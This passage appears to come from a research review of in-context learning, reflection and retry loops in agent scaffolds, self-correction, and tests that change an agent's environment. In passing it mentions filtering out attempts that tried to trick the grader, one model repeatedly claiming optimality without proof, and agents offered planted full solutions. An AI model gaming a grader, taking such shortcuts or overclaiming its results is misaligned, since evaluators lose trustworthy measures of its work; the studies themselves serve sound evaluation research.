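The calculations agree because both multiply each example's output by its input, add up the products, and multiply the total by 0.2 and by 3. The step size of 0.2 is convenient because it equals 1/(1² + 2²), which takes w to its best value in a single step. With a third example, (3, 6), and the same step size, both methods would give 0.2 × (6 + 24 + 54) = 16.8 instead of 6. A model that learned this way would have to adjust the step size to the examples or take several smaller steps.

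### Examples as an implicit change of weights

Dherin and colleagues make a more general claim, which does not require linear attention. They consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary network whose first weight matrix is W. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for the input x alone, and A(C, x) its output when the context C comes before x. Removing the context and changing W by

ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

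leaves the final output unchanged. Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). To check the formula, multiply ΔW by A(x). The last two factors cancel, leaving W[A(C, x) − A(x)], which is exactly the contribution that the missing context would have made.

Applied to the same examples, the formula recovers the gradient step. Dherin and colleagues give a set of weights for linear attention under which the input 3 becomes A(x) = (3, 0) and W = (0, −1). With a step size of 0.2, the example (1, 2) adds −0.6 × (1, 2) to the attention output, and the example (2, 4) adds −1.2 × (2, 4). The total change is (−3, −6), so A(C, x) = (0, −6). W times this change is 6, and therefore

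ΔW = 6 × (3, 0) / 9 = (2, 0).

The changed weights are (2, −1), and multiplying them by (3, 0) gives 6. Reading the two examples had the same effect as raising the first weight from 0 to 2.

The formula requires A(x) to be nonzero and gives the smallest of many changes to W that would preserve the output. That change applies to one input token, so a different token generally needs a different change. In a full transformer, where part of the signal bypasses each layer, the equivalence also requires changing a bias (an added constant) in every block. The model never makes these changes, so its stored weights stay the same and the effect ends when the examples leave the context.

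We can infer little about learning from this result alone, because it holds for any weights, including random ones, and for any prompt. Even a page of gibberish has an equivalent ΔW. Dherin and colleagues also show that processing a prompt token by token can be written as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. The match with ordinary regression is more informative, and it depends on linear attention, a single linear output layer and specially chosen weights.

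### How well the theories describe trained models

The best evidence for these mathematical accounts comes from small transformers trained on regression problems. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that transformers trained from scratch on linear functions could learn new ones from examples in the prompt. They did about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, and still worked when the test data differed from the training data in some ways.

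Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, compared transformers with a simpler network that treats the examples as an unordered set. Both learned in context, but the transformers came closer to least squares and performed better under mild distribution shifts. Both got worse under severe shifts. A model that had learned least squares as a general procedure should have been less affected, so the trained models seem to match the procedure mainly on data like their training data.

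Dherin and colleagues also trained transformers on linear regression. In a ten-layer model, the outputs with the examples matched those with the equivalent weight changes to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra. They then compared the implicit changes with real training on the same examples. Both reduced the error similarly and moved the weights in similar directions. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads its input in order and keeps a running state, the implicit changes did not stabilize as the context grew. These results suggest that a trained transformer's implicit changes can reduce error on a regression task, but none of the experiments involved a language model.

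What a model can learn in context also depends on its training data. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that training distributions that give more weight to rare cases help a model select the right task, especially under distribution shift, but hurt its generalisation to new tasks when training data is limited. Harutyunyan et al. (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that a model trained on instances of a single task stored the task in its weights and ignored the context, while a model trained on diverse synthetic tasks could learn unseen tasks from examples.

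Inference over tasks and error reduction can also be two descriptions of the same calculation. If a model starts with a bell-shaped distribution over all possible values of w and updates it by Bayes' rule, its best prediction is the one given by ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights. A close match to regression in an experiment is therefore not evidence for one account over the other. Neither account implies that a large language model will learn an arbitrary rule from its prompt.

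### Formal tasks with up to 100 examples

De Wynter tested language models more directly, with nine tasks defined by formal rules. In one, called parity, the task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 0s. Others involve checking a path through a maze or tracking the balance of a vending machine. The prompts contained 0 to 100 examples, and each of the four models made 1.89 million predictions.

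Average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples, many more than most few-shot prompts contain. With the best prompt for each task, it reached 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80% for parity, 63% for checking a complete maze solution and 16% for calculating a vending machine's final balance. This spread shows that success on one formal rule does not reliably predict success on another. A small neural network trained on parity scored 95%, but the comparison favours conventional methods because they could learn from 2,000 training examples.

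Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. With two examples and no instructions, the average score on parity was 16%, below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. De Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong and attributed poor results with few examples partly to them.

Other results are better evidence that the models learned from the examples. De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" (quoted in TechTalks' *Is LLM in-context learning real learning?*, 2025). With enough examples, the models were nearly as accurate with these prompts as with meaningful instructions. The random words could not identify the task, so the examples must have done so. But when GPT-4o saw only examples with negative labels, it scored at least as well on average as with ordinary examples, which is hard to explain if it was learning by comparing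 positive and negative cases.

De Wynter measured the brittleness mentioned earlier by testing on new cases drawn from distributions at five distances from the examples' distribution. Accuracy fell with distance, with a slope of −0.4 for examples alone, −0.5 for examples with a description of the task, and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts. The slope would be near zero for a model that had learned the rule itself.

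The size of the chain-of-thought effect is uncertain. The slope was −2.7 for GPT-4o but −0.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, and the standard deviation around the average was 1.9. The sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts also became hard to see when de Wynter separated unreadable answers from wrong ones. Longer answers may therefore have broken the required format more often on unfamiliar cases, which would be a failure to follow the format rather than a failure to learn the rule. De Wynter did not test reasoning models but predicts that they would do better and still be brittle.

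A shift can also expose a model that has learned the wrong rule from its examples. If every travel receipt in the prompt is in euros and every meal receipt is in pounds, the model may learn to sort by currency and then label a taxi fare in pounds as a meal. *In-Context Adaptation*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a benchmark built around such misleading patterns. Transformers trained to predict the next token tended to follow these patterns and failed when the examples came from a new environment. A method called Adaptive Context Engineering, which reconstructs the context, improved results significantly. When such a method helps, an evaluator should compare it with the original context containing the same examples, because the program that rebuilt the prompt may have done part of the adapting.

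### When written reasoning makes induction worse

Chain-of-thought prompting can make it harder for a model to learn from examples even without a shift. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a rule, then asked for the output for a new input. The nine datasets included grid puzzles, operations on lists of numbers, and translations into artificial languages. Unlike the worked solutions in the 2022 experiments, the examples contained no reasoning. The models answered at once in one condition and reasoned first in the other.

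Direct answers were right 5.1 percentage points more often than chain-of-thought answers. This is a relative advantage of about 20%, which implies average scores of roughly 30% for direct answers and 25% for chain-of-thought. The relative advantage was 42% on symbolic tasks and 10% on textual ones. On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the gap widened as they added more. More elaborate methods did even worse. ReAct scored 8.0 points below direct answering, and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, scored 9.6 points below.

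One possible cause is that the reasoning puts text between the examples and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When they placed the model's reasoning before the examples and asked for an immediate answer, accuracy improved substantially but remained below that of ordinary direct answering. On two datasets, reciting irrelevant text did less harm than reasoning, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

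The content of the reasoning also contributed to the failures. The models were worse at stating the rule than at applying one they were given, when the two were tested separately. Writing out steps can help a model carry out a long calculation, but it helps little if the model is following the wrong rule.

On MiniSCAN, a set of small translation puzzles, the models completed both stages correctly on 5.3% of items but got 16.7% right with ordinary chain-of-thought. Zheng and colleagues infer that models often reach the right answer through a pattern they recognise but do not write down. Some of the difference may instead arise because stating a complete rule precisely is harder than applying it to one input. Still, the result suggests that a wrong explanation does not prove the model learned nothing from the examples.

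Reasoning models had mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three datasets, almost the same as the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3 scored with direct answers, but used about 13 times as many tokens. A reasoning model had the highest score on two of the three datasets, but on the third, all three reasoning models scored well below the best direct answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results show that written reasoning can interfere with induction, but not whether it does in newer models.

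### Long prompts of worked solutions

Examples that include reasoning produce a different pattern. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, put up to 128 worked solutions in the prompt. On mathematics, more solutions gave unstable or worse results for models not trained to reason, including Llama 3.3 70B, but generally helped reasoning models. Increasing the number of solutions from 16 to 128 raised Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 66.2% to 73.1% and shortened its own reasoning by 24%.

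Chung and colleagues tested whether the models were learning methods from the solutions by keeping every question and final answer but replacing all the solutions with a copy of the first one. The table gives the geometry scores.

| Model | Examples | Correct solutions | One solution repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 128 | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 66.2% | 67.0% |
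| Qwen3-14B | 128 | 73.1% | 70.6% |

Chung and colleagues take the drops at 128 examples as direct evidence that the models absorbed procedures from the solutions. But the drops are small, at 1.3 points for the 8B model and 2.5 points for the 14B model, and could partly be chance. More than a hundred irrelevant solutions might also have distracted the models. Adding examples raised the 8B model's score by 9.4 points with the correct solutions and by 8.1 points with the repeated one, so most of its gain did not depend on matching each solution to its question. The 14B model kept about half of its gain with the repeated solution.

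Turning off reasoning with 128 examples in the prompt lowered the 14B model's geometry score from 73.1% to 65.8%. But reasoning may help just as much on geometry problems without examples, so this drop doesn't show that it helps the model learn from them. An evaluator could test this by running the model with and without reasoning on different numbers of examples, including zero, and checking whether adding examples raises the score more when reasoning is on.

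The order of the solutions mattered too. Across five random orders of the same examples, scores on reasoning tasks varied more as the number of examples grew, but scores on simple classification stayed stable. De Wynter had also found that shuffling examples had little effect in formal tasks. Chung and colleagues then arranged the solutions so that the content changed gradually from one to the next. With 64 examples, this raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points.

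Chung and colleagues also found that models generally did better with solutions they had written themselves than with those supplied by the dataset, even when their own solutions ended in wrong answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. A model's own wrong solutions are unlikely to contain a method it didn't already know, so at least this part of the benefit looks more like elicitation than learning.

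## Separating feedback from retries in agent scaffolds

Examples in a prompt stay the same while the model works, but an agent scaffold can call the model again after a failure and show it an error message, a criticism or its own notes on what went wrong. Success rates usually rise when a scaffold does this, but they would also rise if the agent simply tried again without feedback. To tell whether the feedback helped, an evaluator has to find where new information enters the loop, then measure how often the same agent succeeds in the same number of attempts without that information.

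### Where new information enters

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation. Only the observation, such as an expense system's message "invalid entry", can bring in outside information.

In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), the model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes this as happening within a single episode. The same weights produce all three texts, so no new information enters unless the critic uses a tool, such as a program that runs the draft's code. The expense agent could criticise its own date and remember that people in Ireland write the day first, but it could not discover that the software had an unusual rule.

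In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues also published in 2023, the agent makes a full attempt at the task, and an evaluation then determines whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a reflection on why, the scaffold resets the environment, and the agent tries again with the reflection in its context. New information comes from the observations during the attempt and the evaluation at the end. The reflection adds no facts of its own, but it determines which lessons the agent carries into the next attempt.

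In tree search over thoughts, the model proposes several next steps, scores them and extends the most promising, returning to an earlier step if a line of reasoning fails. If the model does the scoring, this search adds no outside information either. Language Agent Tree Search applies the idea to sequences of actions, and *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes it as an extension of drawing many samples and keeping the best. A search that carries out its actions receives new information, but it has to undo them before exploring another branch, which is impossible for actions such as sending an email.

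| Loop | Source of new information | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Each observation | The same loop without written thoughts |
| Self-Refine | None, unless the critic uses a tool | Several independent drafts |
| Reflexion | Observations and the evaluation | The same number of attempts without reflections |
| Tree search over thoughts | None, if the model does the scoring | Independent solutions with the same total tokens |

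The examples in a ReAct prompt can complicate the comparison because they often show complete runs. If one shows an agent filing a similar claim, the model may copy its actions. In 2024, Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's benefit came more from examples that resembled the query than from its reasoning. An evaluator can check this by keeping the loop and replacing the examples with runs from another kind of task, then restoring the original examples and removing the thoughts.

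### The equal-attempts baseline

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, and a checker recognises success and stops the loop. The agent's chance of succeeding at least once rises to 51% with two attempts, 66% with three and 76% with four (1 − 0.7⁴). If a scaffold with written reflections shows the same rise, that is no evidence that the agent learned from its failures.

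The evaluator has to run this baseline, because an average success rate is not enough to calculate it. An agent with a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half averages 30%, but four independent attempts would solve only 49% of the tasks. If reflections raised that to 60%, they would have solved some tasks that retries could not, even though 60% is less than the 76% expected from four attempts with a 30% chance on every task.

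Methods given the same number of attempts may use different amounts of computation. Writing a reflection takes an extra model call, and a tree that branches into three proposals at each node for three levels contains 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 proposals before any scoring. Reporting tokens as well as attempts shows whether using the same computation for more retries would have worked better.

The baseline also depends on the checker. Benchmarks can stop an agent at its first correct answer, but an agent in real use often has no reliable way to tell that an answer is correct. The expense system accepted 03/04/2026 and filed the claim under the wrong month. Suppose an agent has up to four attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, and stops when the checker accepts a result. If the checker wrongly accepts 10% of failures, the agent ends with a correct result 68% of the time and an accepted error 16%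 of the time.

### Reflections against plain retries

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the equal-attempts comparison in *VRL-Bench*, with three models and up to six attempts per task. The tasks came from MiniWoB, a set of small computer-control tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Every method started from the same first attempt, so a lucky start could not favour one of them. The scaffold erased its notes between tasks, so the test did not measure whether lessons from one task help on later ones.

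The table gives the share of tasks each model solved within six attempts.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better than plain retries in four of the six comparisons. The largest gain, 16 points for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 8 to 25 points. Of two other ways of writing notes after failures, one beat plain retries in five comparisons and the other in two. So reflections can teach an agent something within a task, but this depends on the model and the environment.

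Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on AlfWorld (household tasks in text) and HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), two benchmarks on which Shinn and colleagues had demonstrated Reflexion. They varied how often the agent saw its reflections. On HotPotQA, the agent answered 36 of 100 questions correctly on the first attempt. After five attempts, it had answered 50 without reflections and 49 with them. On AlfWorld, it failed 58 of 134 tasks at first, then solved 24 of those with plain retries and 26 with reflections. Testing only the agent with reflections would have shown large improvements on both benchmarks, but the agent could have achieved nearly all of them by retrying without reflections.

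Reflection affected individual AlfWorld tasks more than the totals show. The reflecting agent solved 15 tasks that the retrying agent missed, but missed 13 that the retrying agent solved. The agent solved the most tasks, 81.3%, when the scaffold withheld the reflections before about a quarter of the later attempts. It solved 76.1% when the scaffold always showed them and 74.6% when the scaffold never did.

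Reflections can do harm by making attempts less independent. In a hypothetical case, a reflection identifies the real problem half the time and raises each later attempt's chance of success from 30% to 60%. The other half of the time, it identifies the wrong problem and lowers that chance to 10%. If the agent keeps the same reflection, its overall chance of success changes as follows.

| Further attempts | Plain retries | With the reflection |
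|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 2 | 51% | 52% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |

The reflection helps on the next attempt but hurts over three attempts. This resembles the HotPotQA result, where the reflecting agent led by one or two points on attempts two to four and trailed by one point on the fifth, although differences that small could be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², tries to avoid this problem. After each failure, a language model lists alternative approaches and divides the remaining attempts among them. VEX² beat plain retries in all six of the main comparisons, by 1.6 to 17 points, though the intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX included zero. The result suggests an agent can learn more from failure if it treats its explanation of the failure as a guess.

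### Feedback that locates the error

How much a reflection helps also depends on what the agent learns about its failure. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting stock material with little waste. Each program had to run within 60 seconds, use a prescribed method, prove any claim that its answer was the best possible, and come within 1% of the best objective value. A language model checked whether the code followed the method's rules.

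The models succeeded on 853 of 972 first attempts, which left 119 failures. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of them, and one fresh attempt fixed 67. By the tenth attempt, the totals were 117 with reflection and 110 without it. Reflection therefore reduced the number of attempts needed, but retries alone eventually fixed 92% of the failures.

Cheng and colleagues report a larger difference, with 66% of reflection retries succeeding compared with 39% of fresh ones. But each series of retries stopped at its first success, so a few problems that the agent kept failing could add many unsuccessful retries to the total. A fairer comparison, after one retry on the same 119 failures, gives 79% for reflection and 56% for fresh retries.

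The reflecting model saw its failed code, the program's output and the judge's explanation. When the judge rejected the method, the next reflection attempt met all the requirements in 41 of 44 cases. When the only fault was that the answer was too far from the best one, the model was told only that the objective had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Specific feedback probably explains much of this difference, though one kind of fault may also be harder to fix than the other.

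Much of reflection's early advantage came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which made 92 of the 96 claims of optimality that the judge rejected for lack of proof. If those claims had counted as passes, reflection's lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 problems to 8. The judge's explanation partly repeated the rule about proof, which was already in the task instructions, but it also identified where the model's program had broken that rule.

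The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the old code, the judge's explanation and the written reflection. Another condition could give the next attempt the old code and the explanation without asking for a reflection. If attempts succeeded as often without the reflection, the improvement would come from the feedback and the reflection would be unnecessary. For the expense agent, the same test would put "invalid entry" straight into the next attempt's context.

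### Self-correction without outside feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that critics also pointed out that some earlier gains had depended on correct labels. A program that checks the answer key can limit revision requests to wrong answers.

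Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 five-option questions correctly. When it reviews all its answers, it corrects 10 wrong ones but changes 12 right ones to wrong, so its score falls to 58. If the program uses the answer key to keep the right answers unchanged, the score rises to 70. Picking at random from the four remaining options would also correct about 10 of the 40 wrong answers, so the gain to 70 is not evidence that the model can find its mistakes.

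Stav and colleagues found that self-correction worked best where answers were easy to check. They tested five models on SAT problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a list of logical conditions holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. After the models reviewed their answers, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97% to 100%. Reviewing changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice questions from the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one point.

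They did not compare a review with a second independent attempt, but their SAT scores allow a rough check. If a model's average success rate is p, two independent attempts with a perfect checker can solve at most 1 − (1 − p)² of the problems. For Mistral Large, that limit is 57%, so its score of 65% after review suggests that reviewing did more than a second try would have. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 94% after review against a limit of 94%, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 93% against 95%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 83% against 85%. A second try could account for these three models' gains if the model could recognise a correct solution.

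*SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 248 decisions from real research projects. Each model chose between an AI agent's original plan and one based on a senior researcher's correction, then reconsidered twice. It could read more of the project's files but did not find out whether its choice was right.

Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second. Across both orders of the options, the first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, while the second corrected 264 and introduced 305.

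In the first review, the models changed 28% of their about 1,510 wrong answers and 31% of their about 970 right ones. Accuracy rose because they had started with more wrong answers than right ones. On a two-option question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so a model that scores below 50% would gain even by switching at random. In the second review, the models changed 19% of their wrong answers and 28% of their right ones. They showed no overall ability to revise the wrong answers selectively. Sun and colleagues mostly kept cases on which models had given varying answers, so these rates don't apply to research decisions in general.

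A model that reviews its own work can also be too strict or too lenient. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review rejected 35% of correct answers. These rejections did little damage because in 15 of 18 cases the model gave the same answer again. Only 15% of self-review's rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% when a model from another family reviewed the answers. A different model has different weights, so its review can add facts or methods that the original model lacks.

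But a second opinion can also mislead. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) looked at maths questions that the reviewing model had answered correctly alone and the other model had not. When the reviewer saw its own earlier answer, it kept that answer in 467 of 468 cases. When it saw the other model's answer instead, it answered correctly in only 306. Self-review hardly changed any model's total score.

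### Prompting strategies on changing games

Retries also make it easy to report a lucky run. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on four games and ran each combination three times. In the Reflection condition, the model commented on its play after every move. An added module, Oracle, revised a list of rules between games and kept the revision if the next score was higher. Another, Planner, simulated up to three moves ahead.

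The table gives the median score for some of the combinations, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model and game | Ordinary prompt | With added modules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, rock paper scissors | 17.2 (16.0 to 17.9) | Reflection and Oracle: 26 (12 to 36) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, rock paper scissors | 16.5 (16.4 to 19.1) | Reflection and Planner: 11 (10 to 33) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, message delivery | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.1) | Reflection and Planner: −1 (−1 to 1) |
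| Llama 3 8B, two slot machines | 40.4 (37.5 to 41.7) | Reflection and Planner: 34 (30 to 35) |

Mistral Nemo's best run with Reflection and Planner doubled its usual score at rock paper scissors, but its median run was worse than with the ordinary prompt. Oracle can prolong the effect of luck, since one lucky game is enough for it to keep a bad rule. Some of the spread may also come from averaging scores over fewer games. For three of the four models, every Oracle and Planner score is a whole number, which would be unusual for an average over many games.

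Wong and colleagues included a baseline agent that moves at random. On a two-disk Tower of Hanoi, Mistral Nemo succeeded in 2% of games with the ordinary prompt, 20% with Reflection and 42% with Reflection and Oracle. The random agent succeeded in 32%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore only brought the model up to the level of random play, perhaps because the added methods broke up a repeated sequence of bad moves.

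The models could recite the seven-move solution to the three-disk puzzle when asked, but when they played, they averaged 30 moves without finishing. This is an example of the knowing-doing gap, in which a model can state what to do but does something else.

### Knowing the right action and taking it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using a game with ten buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. The agent gets 50 presses and sees the reward after each one. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then keep pressing it.

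The models stopped exploring too soon. With a chain of thought, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 tried only 40% of the buttons, and the 9- and 27-billion versions tried 65%. Without one, all three tried about 25%. The smallest and largest versions didn't explore further when given twice as many presses. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models behaved similarly.

The researchers then asked the 27-billion version to follow a standard rule called upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each button a the value

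average reward of a + α√(log t / N(a)),

where t is the current step, N(a) is the number of times the agent has pressed the button, and α sets the weight on exploration. The second term is large for buttons the agent has seldom pressed and infinite for those it has never pressed. The agent should always choose the button with the highest value.

The values the model wrote out indicated the right button about 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only about a quarter of the time, and 64% of the time it took the "greedy" action, the best of the buttons it had already tried.

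Part of this gap occurs within the written reasoning. In a sample response, the model gave the untried buttons an infinite value, then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. Schmied and colleagues count the model as knowing the right action in such cases because the values are correct, but the model never stated the right conclusion. The result shows that correct intermediate steps don't guarantee a correct action, but it is weaker evidence that the model decided on one action and took another.

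Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning and rewards reduced some of these faults. The share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter version tried rose by about 12 percentage points. The table gives three other results for that version. Its tic-tac-toe scores are averages, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the button that appeared most often in its history, after up to 10 repeats | 70% | 35% |
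| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0.00 |

Schmied and colleagues say that training also narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap directly in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the two smaller ones, so these figures support that claim only indirectly. Training without chain of thought barely brought the 2-billion-parameter model up to the level it had reached with chain of thought and no training.

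The trained model still explored too little. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. Forcing the models to press every button once at the start also improved their results substantially, even without training. They chose much better once they had seen what each button did, so a large part of their problem was that they hadn't gathered this information themselves. All of these models are small or medium-sized and date from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues leave tests of frontier models to future work.

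## Changing the environment to see whether the agent revises its strategy

An agent that completes a task may be following a routine that happens to suit its environment. An evaluator can test whether the agent can revise the routine by changing a condition the routine depends on, without changing the goal or telling the agent. In tests of this kind from September 2026, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. A related test uses games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules by playing. The best official score on one such benchmark rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, and the same model reached 99.9% with a different scaffold.

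### Breaking one assumption

Singh and colleagues tested terminal agents, which type commands on a computer's command line. Each task has an instruction, an environment of files and tools, and a program that grades the result. To build a test, the researchers had GPT-5.5 attempt a task eight times. A language model then listed the assumptions behind the attempts, for example that a directory was writable or that a log file used the usual text encoding. An automated pipeline edited the environment so that one assumption no longer held.

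An arbitrary edit could make the task impossible or leave the agent's method unaffected. The researchers therefore kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed, a revised solution succeeded, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight new attempts. A language model also checked that every successful attempt had responded to the change and that no attempt had tried to trick the grader.

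Other models might not share GPT-5.5's assumptions. But in the final tests, at least 90% of each model's attempts involved the changed component, and at most 2.7% of any model's successes avoided it, as the expense agent does when it picks dates from a pop-up calendar and never encounters the date rule.

The study uses three measures. Suppose an agent has to save a file in the /workspace directory, and it succeeds in 90% of runs when the directory is writable, 50% when it is read-only, and 80% when it is read-only and the instruction states this.

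Adaptation gap = original − changed = 90 − 50 = 40 points

Disclosure gain = disclosed − changed = 80 − 50 = 30 points

Recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap = 30/40 = 75%

Disclosure does not recover the remaining 10 points because the fix itself is difficult. An agent that knows about the problem still has to restore write access or find another way to complete the task.

### Results for seven models

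Each model attempted both versions of every task five times on the same scaffold. The table gives success rates on the first of three task sets, which has 140 pairs.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
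| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

A model's rank on the original tasks did not reliably predict its rank on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points lower than both on the changed ones. Grok-4.20 overtook GPT-OSS-120B. Someone who chose an agent by its ordinary benchmark score could therefore pick the one that copes worse when a tool or setting changes.

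The gap can mislead when models start from very different success rates. On the third task set, drawn from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 66.0% to 54.0%. Their gaps are similar, at 14.3 and 12.0 points, but Mistral lost two-thirds of its successes and DeepSeek less than a fifth. Reporting both the gap and the share of successes a model keeps is safer than reporting the gap alone.

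The average gap is also a poor estimate of how often real changes make agents fail, because the pipeline is designed to produce changes that lower a weaker agent's success rate. The differences between models are more informative, although GPT-5.5 may have an advantage on tasks that the researchers kept only if it could solve them.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

When the instruction disclosed the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap (range 59.2% to 82.1%), or about 22 points for a model with the average gap of 30.7 points. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, though the agents may still have seen signs of the change.

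To find where agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to label each step of the runs on changed tasks. An agent counted as recognising the change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, diagnosing it if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and revising its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

| Model | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
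| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

The two models detected a problem equally often, but Grok often failed to identify the cause. It repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, it made another on the next step 45% of the time. Blind retries like these can look like adaptation when they happen to succeed.

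One task asked the agent to start a server in the background. Agents usually did this with a command called nohup, which the researchers had replaced with a script that blocked it. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another run of the same task, the same model with the same weights kept using nohup and never got the server working.

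Silent changes are harder to notice. In another task, the agent had to count the error messages in some log files, which the researchers had saved in an unusual encoding with an extra zero byte after each letter. Ordinary searches therefore found nothing. Both models treated the counts of zero as suspicious. GPT-5.4-mini then inspected the bytes and decoded the files. GPT-5.5, the stronger model overall, repeated similar searches and wrongly concluded that the words were absent.

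For every model, revisions that followed a diagnosis led to success more often than revisions without one. The success rate was 96% with a diagnosis and 68% without for GPT-5.5, and 57% and 16% for Mistral-Large-3. The difference may be partly because environment changes that are hard to diagnose are also hard to fix. The judge relied on visible reasoning, commands and outputs, so it could miss a diagnosis that an agent acted on without writing down.

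### Discoveries that agents leave unused

An agent can also fail to use information that would help it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks and counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or ran it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, where agents handle email and other everyday apps, one command would return the full solution. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read that the command would do this in 97.5% of runs, but called it in only 0.5%.

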